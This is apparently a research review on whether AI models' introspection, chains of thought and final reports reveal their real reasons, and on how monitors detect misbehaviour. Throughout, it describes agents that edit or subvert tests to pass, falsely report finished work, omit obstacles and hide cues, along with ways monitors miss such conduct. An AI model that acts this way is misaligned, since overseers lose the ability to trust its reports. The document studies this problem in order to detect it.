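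In the most direct tests, researchers alter a model's internal state and ask whether it notices. Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept to a Claude model and asked whether it detected an "injected thought". At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the change and named the concept in about 20% of trials, before the concept had appeared in its answer. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. In one failed trial with the pattern for "ocean", it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

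Lindsey counts a report as introspection only if it meets four conditions:

1. It is accurate.
2. It would have been different if the internal state had been different.
3. The model didn't work it out by reading its own output.
4. The model registered internally that it was in that state, and didn't just blurt out a word that the state made more likely.

Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the fourth. The second matters most for an agent's reasons, since an explanation such as "I changed the tests because they were out of date" may be accurate by luck.

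Later experiments support a narrower conclusion. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test on large open models and found that the models could detect that something was unusual but couldn't reliably identify it, and tended to guess common, concrete concepts. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes the related criticism that models can't reliably distinguish a change to their internal state from a change to their input. An agent with this kind of awareness might notice that something had influenced it but be wrong about what it was.

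How people ask a model about itself may matter a great deal. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers altered a model's activations only while it read earlier text, then asked it about the change later. With a plain question, the probability of a "yes" was 0.3%, against 0.2% when they had altered nothing. When they explained how a model might gain access to its earlier states, the probability rose to 39.9%, while false alarms increased by only 0.6 percentage points. The information had been available, but the plain question barely brought it out. A user who asks "why did you do that?" may also fail to bring out information the model has.

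Training a model to report on itself can produce reports that are accurate for the wrong reasons. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained hundreds of versions of eight models to report simple internal signals, such as the activity of a single neuron. They warn that a model can learn to rely on something that usually accompanies the signal, so that its reports are accurate only when the two occur together. They found that reports could depend on the signal itself, but that training on correct answers did not guarantee this.

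*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a state that affects a model without appearing in its reports. The researchers gave a model an internal state associated with pain. The state changed the model's behaviour, and they could still detect it at the point where the model formed its answer. They could also train the model to name the state without error. Without that training, the model almost never reported it more often than in comparable controls, even when they asked while the state was present, and the largest excess was 2.2 percentage points.

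## Testing whether a stated reason was the real one

Since nobody can tell whether a stated reason was the real one just by reading it, researchers change something and see what happens to the behaviour or the explanation. They have three main kinds of test:

- Plant a cue that changes the model's answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it.
- Edit the written reasoning or cut it short, then check whether the answer changes.
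- Change the facts that an explanation cites, then check whether the behaviour changes as the explanation implies.

Most of these tests use a single question and answer, often multiple choice, because that makes it easy to tell whether the answer has changed. Agents that take many steps are harder to test.

### Planting a cue

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test, in which hints changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. The essay *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that if two prompts differ only in the hint, and the model writes similar reasoning but gives different answers, then the written reasoning can't be the only thing that determines the answer.

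Researchers now usually run the test in four steps:

1. Ask a question without the cue and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep only the questions on which the model switches to that option.
4. Count how many of the explanations for these switches credit the cue.

The result is the disclosure rate:

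disclosure rate = switches whose explanation credits the cue / all switches to the cued option

For example, if a cue changes a model's answer on 200 of 1,000 questions, and 50 of the explanations for those 200 answers give the cue as a reason, the rate is 50/200, or 25%. The other 800 questions are excluded because the cue didn't change the model's answer.

Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Chen and colleagues also found a rate of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, and 39% for the open model DeepSeek-R1. They used six kinds of cue, including a user's opinion, an answer key in the question's metadata and code that seemed to come from the grading program.

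### Correcting for chance

A model may answer the same question differently when asked again, so some of the 200 switches might have happened without the cue. In those cases the model has no influence to disclose, and counting them makes it look less open than it is. Chen and colleagues corrected for this, but *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* points out that their correction assumes chance switches land equally often on every option.

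Suppose each of the 1,000 questions has four options. The model first chose one and the cue points to another, which leaves two. If the model switched to one of these two on 80 questions, chance seems to produce about 40 switches per option. About 40 of the 200 switches to the cued option would then have happened without the cue, and the cue caused the other 160. If all 50 disclosures are among those 160, the corrected rate is 50/160, or 31%.

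For questions with *n* options, write *D* for the number of disclosures, *S* for switches to the cued option and *O* for switches to the remaining options:

corrected rate = *D* / (*S* − *O*/(*n* − 2))

This correction fails when the cue points to the right answer. Such a cue can only switch answers that were wrong at first, and on a second attempt the model is more likely to find the right answer than to pick any particular wrong one. If chance alone would produce 100 switches to the right answer and 10 to each of the other two options, the formula subtracts only 10 from the 200 and gives 50/190, or 26%. But the cue caused only 100 of the switches, so the true rate is 50/100, or 50%.

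The same replication tested how much this matters by repeating the uncued questions that models had got wrong, for five attempts in total, and dropping any that a model ever got right. This removed about 41% of them. Almost every model then disclosed correct cues more often. All thirty models still disclosed correct cues less often than incorrect ones, but the median gap fell from 34 percentage points to 19.

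Measuring the effect of chance directly is safer. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked each question ten times with the cue and ten times without it, and treated the cue as a cause only if it raised the share of matching answers by at least 50 percentage points. This takes many more runs, but it requires no assumption about which answers the model switches to by chance.

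### Disclosure rates since Chen and colleagues

Young gave 498 questions to 12 open reasoning models, with six kinds of cue. The models switched to the cued answer in 10,276 cases that a text-based judge could assess, and disclosed the cue in 69.7% of them. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted them poorly. Young did not correct for chance, so the true rates may be higher.

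The kind of cue also made a large difference.

| Cue | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| A claim that the model had given this answer before | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| A statement of the answer the automatic grader expects | 77.7% |
| An answer obtained through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

Models most often disclosed the cues that involved breaking rules, though one might expect them to hide these. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. These results are somewhat reassuring, but the cue came from someone else, and a model might be less open about a bad purpose of its own. Young's wording may also have encouraged disclosure, since the unauthorised-access cue told the model to use the information, which made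 it natural to discuss.

Anthropic's safety reports have said that hint-based tests no longer work on its recent models because these models rarely use the hints. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes this. Every Claude model it tested still followed some incorrect hints, though less often than the older models had. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed a small black square marking a wrong option on 24% of the questions where it could have made a difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed incorrect hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. The companies show only summaries of the newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models' reasoning, so a hint missing from a summary might have appeared in the full text. The author used an automated research system to run the experiments and was about 85% confident that the basic conclusions were right.

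### Deciding whether an explanation credits the cue

Young measured an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. To explain the difference, he suggests that his cues were more explicit, that the model may have changed and that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements.

Researchers usually have another language model judge which explanations credit the cue, and the choice of judge could account for much of the difference. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* gave the same DeepSeek-R1 transcripts to two judges. Claude 3 Opus, a model from the same period as the original study, found a disclosure rate close to 39%, while the much newer Claude Opus 4.8 found far more disclosure. Nobody had established the correct labels, so there was no way to tell which judge was better.

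Young found the same problem when he compared his main judge with a second method, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three other models. The overall rate was 82.6% with the second method and 69.7% with the main judge. For the model Qwen3.5-27B, the rates were 98.9% and 68.3%, respectively.

Disclosure is hard to judge partly because a model can mention a cue without saying that it influenced the answer. For example, a model may work out that the answer is B and then add that the professor agrees. A search for the word "professor" would count this as disclosure, but a strict judge should not, because the explanation presents the professor's view as a check on an answer the model had already reached.

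The result also depends on which text the judge reads. In a rougher keyword comparison, Young found that models acknowledged the cue in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b mentioned it in 93.0% of its reasoning and never in its answers. Young describes this as suppression, but a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Whatever the explanation, someone who sees only the answer usually won't learn about the cue.

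### What a disclosure rate leaves out

A cue can influence a model without changing its answer, perhaps by making it more confident in that answer. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that the models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67–76% of cases. Many also failed to mention the cue in these cases, but it is harder to say whether they should have, since nothing shows that the cue affected them.

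A disclosure rate also doesn't account for false admissions. A model that cited the cue every time would score 100%, even if the cue had usually made no difference. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by including cases where the cue matched the answer the model would have given anyway. In one experiment, users described a personal dispute and gave their own opinion about who was in the wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 read another model's replies and explained why that model had agreed with the user. Claude attributed the agreement to the user's opinion in all 150 cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and in all 150 where it had not. The disclosure rate would be 100%, but a reader could not tell from the explanations when the opinion had mattered.

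A score of 100% is even possible without changing the model. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proves this for a system that checks whether an explanation credits the cue and removes the cue if it doesn't. If the model always responds to the same prompt in the same way, removing the cue restores its original answer, so the only switched answers left are those whose explanations credit the cue. This helps the user, because an uncredited cue no longer affects the answer. But the score doesn't measure how open the model would be without this system.

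### Editing or cutting short the reasoning

The second kind of test, which includes Jia and Mu's experiment with inserted errors, does not need a cue. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short, added mistakes to it and paraphrased it, then checked whether the models still gave the same answers. How much the answers depended on the text varied a good deal between tasks. The result is usually a flip rate:

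flip rate = answers that change after the edit / all answers tested

If a model gives the same answer after losing half its reasoning, it evidently didn't need the missing half. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) shows why a changed answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model relied on what the missing text said.

In one study, an assistant followed a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent. It used Qwen3-8B, a small open model that can run with or without written reasoning. Without reasoning, the model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, this fell to 23.2%, but the model missed 57.9% of its chances to say something useful.

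When Mendi and Bent cut the reasoning off halfway, 27.7% of the decisions changed. When they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, 40.3% changed. Almost all the changes were from silence to speaking, which is what the model does when it doesn't reason at all. Interrupting the reasoning therefore seems to have pushed the model back towards speaking, whatever the missing text said, so the 27.7% probably doesn't measure how many decisions the missing half had determined.

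Mendi and Bent use the difference between the two rates to estimate how much the content of the reasoning matters. Out of 1,000 decisions, replacing the reasoning with filler would change 403, and cutting it in half would change 277. Keeping the first half therefore preserves 126 decisions, or 12.6%. They call this effect modest but statistically reliable.

The estimate may be too low for the reasoning as a whole, because both conditions leave out the second half. Mendi and Bent also tried to predict the decision from the model's internal activations, using a score where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, the score was still about what they could get from the text of the conversation alone. At the end it was 0.976, so the most important part of the reasoning may come late.

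The flawed measure also made a poor training target. Mendi and Bent rewarded the model when its full reasoning led to a correct decision that differed from the one it made when they cut the reasoning short. Across three training runs, the difference between filler and half the reasoning was 6.3 to 11.0 percentage points, no better than the original 12.6. They suggest that the model could earn the reward by depending on some reasoning being present, without depending more on its content.

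As with the inserted errors, even a well-controlled version of this test shows only that the text affected the decision, not that the reason stated in it was the real one. The stated reason may not even be clear. Mendi and Bent asked two people to sort 120 pieces of reasoning into five categories of reason for speaking, or to mark them as having no clear reason, and the two agreed on only 38.3%. These results come from one small model and artificial conversations, but a flip rate without a filler control could be misleading in any task where interrupting the reasoning changes how the model works.

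### Changing the facts an explanation cites

If an agent says it edited the tests because they were out of date, and that was its real reason, it would leave them alone when they were clearly current. An explanation like this implies what the agent would do in other circumstances, so researchers can test it by creating those circumstances.

Karvonen and colleagues built an automated system that does this for unexpected behaviour, mostly in real users' conversations. It collects 30 responses to a prompt, looks for something odd that happens in many of them, and has a language model edit the prompt to find the cause. The measure is simply a change in frequency:

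effect of an edit = rate of the behaviour after the edit − rate before it

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a program that contained the function randomNum(max, min). Despite the names, the function adds the second number to a random number below the first, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. When it removed the rest of the program instead, the error rate stayed around 90%. The names, rather than the surrounding code, therefore seem to have misled the model.

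With 30 responses before and after an edit, random variation alone can often shift the rate of a behaviour by more than ten percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues therefore counted an edit as changing the behaviour only if the rate moved by at least 50 points, and as having no effect if it moved by 15 or less. They left out edits that fell in between.

Karvonen and colleagues then scored each explanation by how much it helped a second model, the predictor, estimate the chance that a proposed edit to the transcript would change the behaviour. An informative explanation should help the predictor do better than it does with the transcript alone. Untrained models' explanations of their own behaviour gave no such improvement. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reported the opposite, that models' explanations did help to predict their behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks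 may account for the difference, since the earlier work had models classify structured data and theirs concerned odd behaviour in open-ended conversations.

This kind of test has weaknesses too. An edit may change more than intended, and a model may have two reasons that are each enough to produce its answer, so removing one doesn't change the answer. Many explanations also rely on general knowledge that the experimenter can't remove by editing the prompt, such as the fact that a drug is dangerous in pregnancy.

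An agent can pass the experiment without revealing its purpose. For example, an agent might want the tests to pass by any means but edit them only when it has an excuse. It would change outdated tests and leave current ones alone, as its explanation implies. To expose its purpose, the experimenter would also have to change what the agent stands to gain, for example by supplying outdated tests that already pass.

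### Tools that read the network

Karvonen and colleagues used the same task to test whether tools for inspecting a network help explain its behaviour. They gave the predictor three tools, one at a time. One was an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The others were a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words, and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks it down into features with short labels.

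None of them helped. The scores below are for predictions about Gemma-3-27B, again on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

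The result was the same for a second target model, for a model that reasons in writing, and after another AI model's overnight attempt to find better prompts and settings. The predictors did use the tools, which sometimes corrected their guesses but sometimes led them to abandon a right answer. For instance, while looking up streamers' goals on the video site Twitch, Gemma requested a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from an unrelated tool's default setting. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

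The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder explicitly identified the cause in only three.

However, such tools have helped researchers find odd behaviours that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model, perhaps because these behaviours leave unusual traces that the prompt can't account for. Karvonen and colleagues also barred the predictor from altering activations, since that would have come close to running the experiment itself. Every behaviour in their test had a cause that someone could find by editing the prompt, whereas developers most need these tools when no such experiment is possible. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to check an agent's stated reasons just by reading its activations.

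### What a low disclosure rate means

Researchers disagree about what to conclude when a model follows cues without mentioning them. Barez and colleagues take such results as a reason not to treat a chain of thought as an explanation of how the model reached its answer. The 2025 version of their paper, *CoT Is Not Explainability*, estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret models. The share was higher among papers on medical AI (16 of 42) and autonomous systems (17 of 27), where mistakes can be dangerous.

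METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) examines whether a model's chain of thought contains enough information for developers to monitor the model, even if it leaves things out. METR treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad, not as the model's account of itself. METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise have answered. According to its *June–August 2025 progress report*, when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the reasoning that the model had used it.

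These two positions are compatible, because a scratchpad can show that a model used a complicated clue and still explain its answer poorly. METR's result is also less relevant to simple cues that a model can follow without working anything out, such as a claim about the model's own earlier answer.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object more directly to the cue test. They argue that an explanation that leaves out a cue may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because a few sentences can't include all the many influences on a network's computation.

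They first ran the cue test on three small models and found that at least 80% of switches went undisclosed in every setting. They then applied two other tests to the explanations that had failed the cue test. First, they replaced all the reasoning with three dots, which changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings and in as many as 60% in one setting. Second, they trained the model to forget one written step at a time and checked whether its answer changed when it responded without reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half the explanations they could test contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

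These results show that text that leaves out the cue can still affect an answer. The exact figures are less certain because replacing the reasoning with dots also disrupts its format, as the filler did in Mendi and Bent's experiment, and because an explanation could pass the forgetting test even if only one of its steps mattered.

Zaman and Srivastava also asked for many explanations of the same answer, on the theory that a model which had merely been brief would sooner or later mention the cue. Their measure, faithful@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* explanations does so. If a model produced *n* switched answers to a question and *c* of them disclosed the cue, then for that question:

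faithful@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*, so the fraction is the chance that all *k* explanations omit the cue. Google's gemma-3-4b reached almost 90% at 16 explanations when the cue was a professor's opinion, while the other two models stayed below 50%. Extra explanations hardly helped when the cue was an answer key in the metadata or a pattern of black squares.

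If a model disclosed the cue 13.4% of the time on every question, the chance of at least one disclosure in 16 attempts would be 1 − 0.866^16, or 90%. A model that concealed the cue on most attempts would produce the same figure, so a rising curve shows that the model can mention the cue, but not that it left the cue out for brevity. The 90% also overstates how often a user would see the cue disclosed, since a user normally reads only one explanation.

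Their last argument is that a cue can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For example, a professor's opinion may lead a model to write an argument for B, which then leads it to answer B. Zaman and Srivastava tested for this indirect influence with causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate step from the part that doesn't. They found that reasoning could carry part of a cue's influence without ever naming the cue.

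This is good evidence that such reasoning is not always added after the model has settled on an answer. The argument for B helped produce the answer, but the model wrote that argument because of the professor's opinion, and the reader has no way of knowing this. If the professor had favored C, the model might have argued just as fluently for C. The cause missing from the stated reasoning may be the one that matters to someone trying to work out an agent's purpose.

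### Leaving out a cause and giving a false one

Zaman and Srivastava's objection shows that a disclosure rate combines two failures. An explanation may give one real reason but omit another, or it may give a reason that played no part. Karvonen and colleagues found an example of each when they ran their system on Qwen3-8B with written reasoning.

The first is an omission. A user asked for an alternative history and described Woodrow Wilson as "the world's first fascist dictator". In 29 of 30 responses, the model instead wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson. Its reasoning planned the politics of the story, but in 27 of the 30 cases it didn't say how it would portray Wilson. When the system gave the character a fictional name, the peace-seeking description appeared in only 3 of 30 responses. The model's knowledge of the real Wilson had overridden the user's request, and a reader would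 not have predicted this from the reasoning.

The second is a false justification. A user gave the model a list of 14 television shows and asked it to pick two and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its stated reason was that the show had been a big hit. But the show was also first on the list. When the system moved it to the end, the model picked it in 4 of 30 responses, or 13%. Picking two shows at random would include it 14% of the time, so its popularity seems to have had little effect on the choice.

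Combining two of the tests could separate these failures in the earlier example, where the explanations for 150 of the 200 switched answers didn't credit the cue. The experimenter would leave the cue in place and change the fact that each explanation cited instead. If the answer changes, the stated reason contributed and the explanation was incomplete. If the answer stays the same, the stated reason was probably a false justification, because it wasn't needed when the cue was present and hadn't been enough to produce that answer without the cue. Two models could both have a disclosure rate of 25% even if one gave incomplete explanations in all 150 cases and the other gave false reasons in all of them.

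Asking a model about a suspected omission may not help. When Karvonen and colleagues asked models whether removing a cue would change their answers, the replies were close to useless. Qwen3-8B said yes almost every time, whether or not the cue had mattered. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B almost always said no when the cue was a user's opinion, and recognised only 19% of the cases in which a cue had changed its answer to a factual question. Training on the results of other experiments made both models more accurate, but generally no more accurate than Claude Opus 4.8, which had only the transcript.

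## Explanations of long tasks and what their readers can learn from them

Most of the tests described so far compare one answer with one explanation. On a long task, an agent may make dozens of decisions, each of which changes what it sees next, and then summarize them in a few sentences.

Even if an agent rarely departs from its decisions, it becomes likely to do so at least once over many steps. Suppose that at each step an agent has a 1.4% chance of doing something other than what it just decided to do, and that these slips are independent. The chance of at least one slip in a 50-step task is then 1 − 0.986^50, or about 51%.

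Long tasks also give users far more to read. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had a small open model find its way through a maze. In the attempts they analysed most closely, it wrote an average of about 25,000 tokens of reasoning to make about 13 moves. Few users would read that much to check such a simple task, so most will rely on the final report.

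### The path from belief to report

An agent's path to its final report has five parts, and each part after the first can fail to follow from the one before it. In the table, the agent from the running example starts out knowing that the program is wrong and the tests are right.

| Part | What the agent has at this point | What could go wrong next |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | "The expected results are right." | Its reasoning treats them as out of date. |
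| Reasoning | "The program rounds the total wrongly, so the rounding needs correcting." | It decides to change the expected results. |
| Stated decision | "I'll correct the rounding." | It edits the test file. |
| Action | An edited test file | It reports that it repaired the program. |
| Final report | "I fixed the bug." | The user assumes that the program works. |

The user sees the same closing message wherever the path breaks, so the message alone can't show which link failed.

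### Knowing that the way is blocked

Okcu and colleagues studied the link between belief and action. They gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b a nine-by-nine text maze in which it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. The model could see the whole maze at every step. They examined three decisions in which it tried to walk into a wall. When they asked it separately whether the way was blocked, it correctly answered yes each time.

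Three hand-picked cases can't show how often this happens. The model also answered in a separate run, so it may have worked out something it hadn't considered when it chose the move. The cases do show that asking an agent what it knows is a poor way to find out what it acted on.

Okcu and colleagues also measured the link across 3,194 decisions. They define the belief-action gap as the value an agent loses by not taking the action that is best according to its own beliefs. For example, suppose an agent is 80% sure that it is beside the door and 20% sure that it is one row too low. Moving right is worth 10 if the agent is beside the door and nothing otherwise. Moving up is worth 4 if the agent is beside the door and 8 if it is too low. On average, moving right is worth 8 and moving up is worth 4.8, so an agent that moves up has a gap of 3.2. An agent that knew its position could always make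 the better move, which would be worth 9.6 on average. The difference of 1.6 between 9.6 and 8 is due to uncertainty and isn't part of the gap.

When the model could reason before moving, the average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268, while the loss due to uncertainty rose from 0.214 to 0.314. Reasoning seems to have made the model's moves fit its beliefs better, even though its beliefs about where it was became less definite.

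These figures are rough because nobody can observe the model's beliefs or values directly. Okcu and colleagues estimated its beliefs from its activations and its values from the moves it chose. After the model had reasoned, their estimate of its exact position was right only 13.1% of the time, and their estimate of its values predicted 45.2% of its moves, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. If they misjudged a belief, a move that fitted the model's real belief would look inconsistent.

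They also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move immediately. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, they could identify a sentence that announced the final choice. The preference had almost always settled before that sentence, typically about 520 tokens earlier. Someone reading the text as it appeared would have thought the choice was still open.

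The remaining text could still have changed the outcome. When Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence stating that the model's second-choice move was correct, the model usually switched to that move. Even when it had given its preferred move a probability of at least 95%, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of all cases.

The reader may also struggle to explain why the model changed its preferred move. Okcu and colleagues checked six reported beliefs around each of 682 such changes. At least one belief switched between right and wrong in only 14 cases. The model's own reports would usually not have supported an explanation such as "it turned left because it noticed the wall".

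### From reasoning to decision to action

Researchers can use poker to test two more links, because a simple rule can specify what an agent should do with its cards. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play Texas Hold'em against each other and checked separately whether their decisions followed from their reasoning and whether their actions followed from their decisions.

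Agents almost always carried out the decision they stated when Wang identified that decision correctly. He first used a program that searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last match as the decision. Measured this way, the action contradicted the decision 26.4% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When he had the agents write their decision on a separate labelled line, the rates were 0.7% and 1.8%. The search had often picked up an option that the agent had mentioned and rejected.

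The measured rate therefore fell by more than a factor of ten because the method changed, so comparing such rates between studies can mislead. The low figures may also understate how often agents depart from their stated plans in long tasks. The labelled line came directly before the action, so the agent only had to repeat a word it had just written. A coding agent may state its plan dozens of steps before making an edit that breaks it.

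For the link between reasoning and decision, Wang asked agents to write down four things:

- their equity, roughly the share of the pot they could expect to win;
- the pot odds, which are the cost of calling divided by what the pot would then contain;
- the rule;
- their decision.

The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and call otherwise. In one case, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, as when a player must pay 10 chips to stay in a pot of 50. It restated the rule, which required a raise, and then called, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

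Haiku's decision differed from the reference 731 times out of 1,928, and Wang could analyse 653 of these errors. In 37.8% of them, the agent had misjudged its equity. In 33.4%, its numbers were reasonable but its decision broke the rule it had just written. The rest were close calls. Breaking its own rule accounted for only 8.4% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors, so this weakness depends on the model.

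All but one of Haiku's 218 rule-breaking decisions were too cautious. Wang argues that an agent that couldn't compare two numbers would err in both directions, so Haiku must have been overriding the rule. This is plausible, but the imbalance also depends on how often the rule required a raise, since an agent told to raise can only err by being too cautious. Better evidence for his explanation comes from an experiment in which he told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and not to add caveats about the hand, and it broke the rule in 6.8% of decisions instead of 13.9%.

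A reader who took the rule as Haiku's reason would predict its play badly. The remark about marginal strength, which looks like an afterthought, predicted its play better. A coding agent might likewise state a sound principle about leaving tests alone and then give an exception in the next sentence. Wang's results come from one preprint about one card game, and writing out the rule may have changed how the agents played.

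### A conclusion that survives a contrary premise

Another way to test the reasoning is to reverse one of its premises. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) replaced the first step of an agent's reasoning with one that contradicted it, then let the agent continue. The agent used GPT-4o, and a second model scored how similar the new answer was to the original. In one case, the agent had to start from the premise that humans are not causing climate change, but its final answer was almost the same as before, with a similarity of 0.97 out of 1.

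The conclusion survived in 76.7% of 30 such tests. By subject, it survived 96% of the time in science, 92% in general knowledge and 20% in mathematics. These figures warrant caution because Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 questions but gives the overall rate for only 30 tests, and the 96% and 92% rates could not both come from 30 tests.

Khanzadeh concludes that the reasoning is theatre and that the model answers from what it already knows. But he also observes that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original view. If it wrote that the premise was false and explained why, its reasoning correctly showed how it reached the answer. In their experiment with inserted errors, Jia and Mu counted such corrections separately from answers that ignored the error.

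The difference between subjects is more informative. A model can recall the cause of climate change, but not the result of a long calculation. An agent's reasons for acting may be more like recalled facts. If it habitually edits failing tests, changing a sentence in its reasoning may not stop it. But Khanzadeh's agent only answered questions, so the experiment doesn't show how a contrary premise would affect an agent that was changing files.

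### Reports of work that was not done

The last link, between what the agent did and what it reports, matters most to ordinary users. The coding studies described at the start found that false reports mostly claim too much. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues tested this link at OpenAI by giving models impossible tasks. Some were questions about a chart whose image was missing. Others required web browsing or coding, but every tool call failed. Another model judged whether the agent claimed to have finished or failed to disclose the problem.

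Guan and colleagues also tested whether a monitor, a model that reads an agent's output for a particular kind of behaviour, could detect these false reports. The monitor missed a larger share of them than of any other misbehaviour in the same group of tests, including sabotage and cheating on code. Guan and colleagues suggest this is because an agent doesn't need to reason about how to write "done".

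In other experiments, models faced coding problems that were impossible to solve as written, so they could pass the tests only by subverting them. One model did so and told the user that it had implemented the fix, without mentioning in its reasoning that it was doing anything wrong. Another called its trick "arguably cheating" in its reasoning.

Recent models seem to fabricate less but omit more. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that, according to OpenAI's system card, Astra fabricated completed work much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But thezvi quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that the later GPT-6.2 models have more frequent omissions. These may be harder for users to catch, because a false claim gives them something to check. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* now lists concealing or misrepresenting obstacles among the failures it tests for.

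People can also fail to notice poor work when the agent hasn't reported anything false. Wang cites a 2025 experiment by Anthropic in which Claude agents negotiated on people's behalf. The weaker agents got worse results, but the people they represented couldn't tell.

### Measuring what a reader can tell

Nobody can read everything an agent writes, so developers increasingly have one model check another. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one advanced agent now typically reviews another's actions and the reasoning text used to plan them.

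Monitorability is how well such a reader, human or machine, can tell what an agent is doing. Guan and colleagues define it as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of the agent's actions, such as whether they are harmful. Monitorability depends on the reader as well as the agent, since even a perfect explanation in French is useless to a monitor that doesn't understand French.

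An explanation can help a monitor even if it isn't faithful. If an agent always writes "Let's hack" before it cheats, a monitor can catch the cheating even if those words had no effect on what the agent did. But a faithful explanation may not help if the monitor fails to recognize what it implies.

Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying two rates:

monitorability score = true positive rate × true negative rate

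The true positive rate is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags. The true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. Suppose an agent tampers with the tests in 100 of 1,000 sessions. A monitor that flags 80 of these and does not flag 810 of the other 900 has rates of 0.8 and 0.9, so it scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A monitor that flagged sessions by coin toss would score 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and one that flagged every session would score zero.

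They chose this measure because it doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is, which lets them compare an agent that often misbehaves with one that rarely does. But a user can't tell from the score how much to trust a flag. In the example, 80 of the monitor's 170 flags are correct. If the agent tampered in only 10 of 10,000 sessions, the same monitor would correctly flag 8 sessions and wrongly flag 999. It would still score 0.72, although fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

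### What OpenAI's tests found

To calculate the score, researchers have to know what the agent really did. Guan and colleagues use three kinds of test to establish this without relying on the agent's reasoning:

- An intervention test plants a cue, such as a hint, and asks whether the monitor can tell that it affected the answer. As a check, the researchers also show the monitor answers that the model gave without the hint, but tell it that the hint was there.
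- A process test uses problems that can be solved only in a few known ways. For instance, one physics question asks for the speed of a particle that travels 1,000 metres in its short lifetime, and experts identified three routes to the answer. If the model gets it right, the monitor should find one of these routes in its output.
- An outcome test uses behaviour that shows in the result. If the tests pass on an impossible coding problem, the agent must have subverted them.

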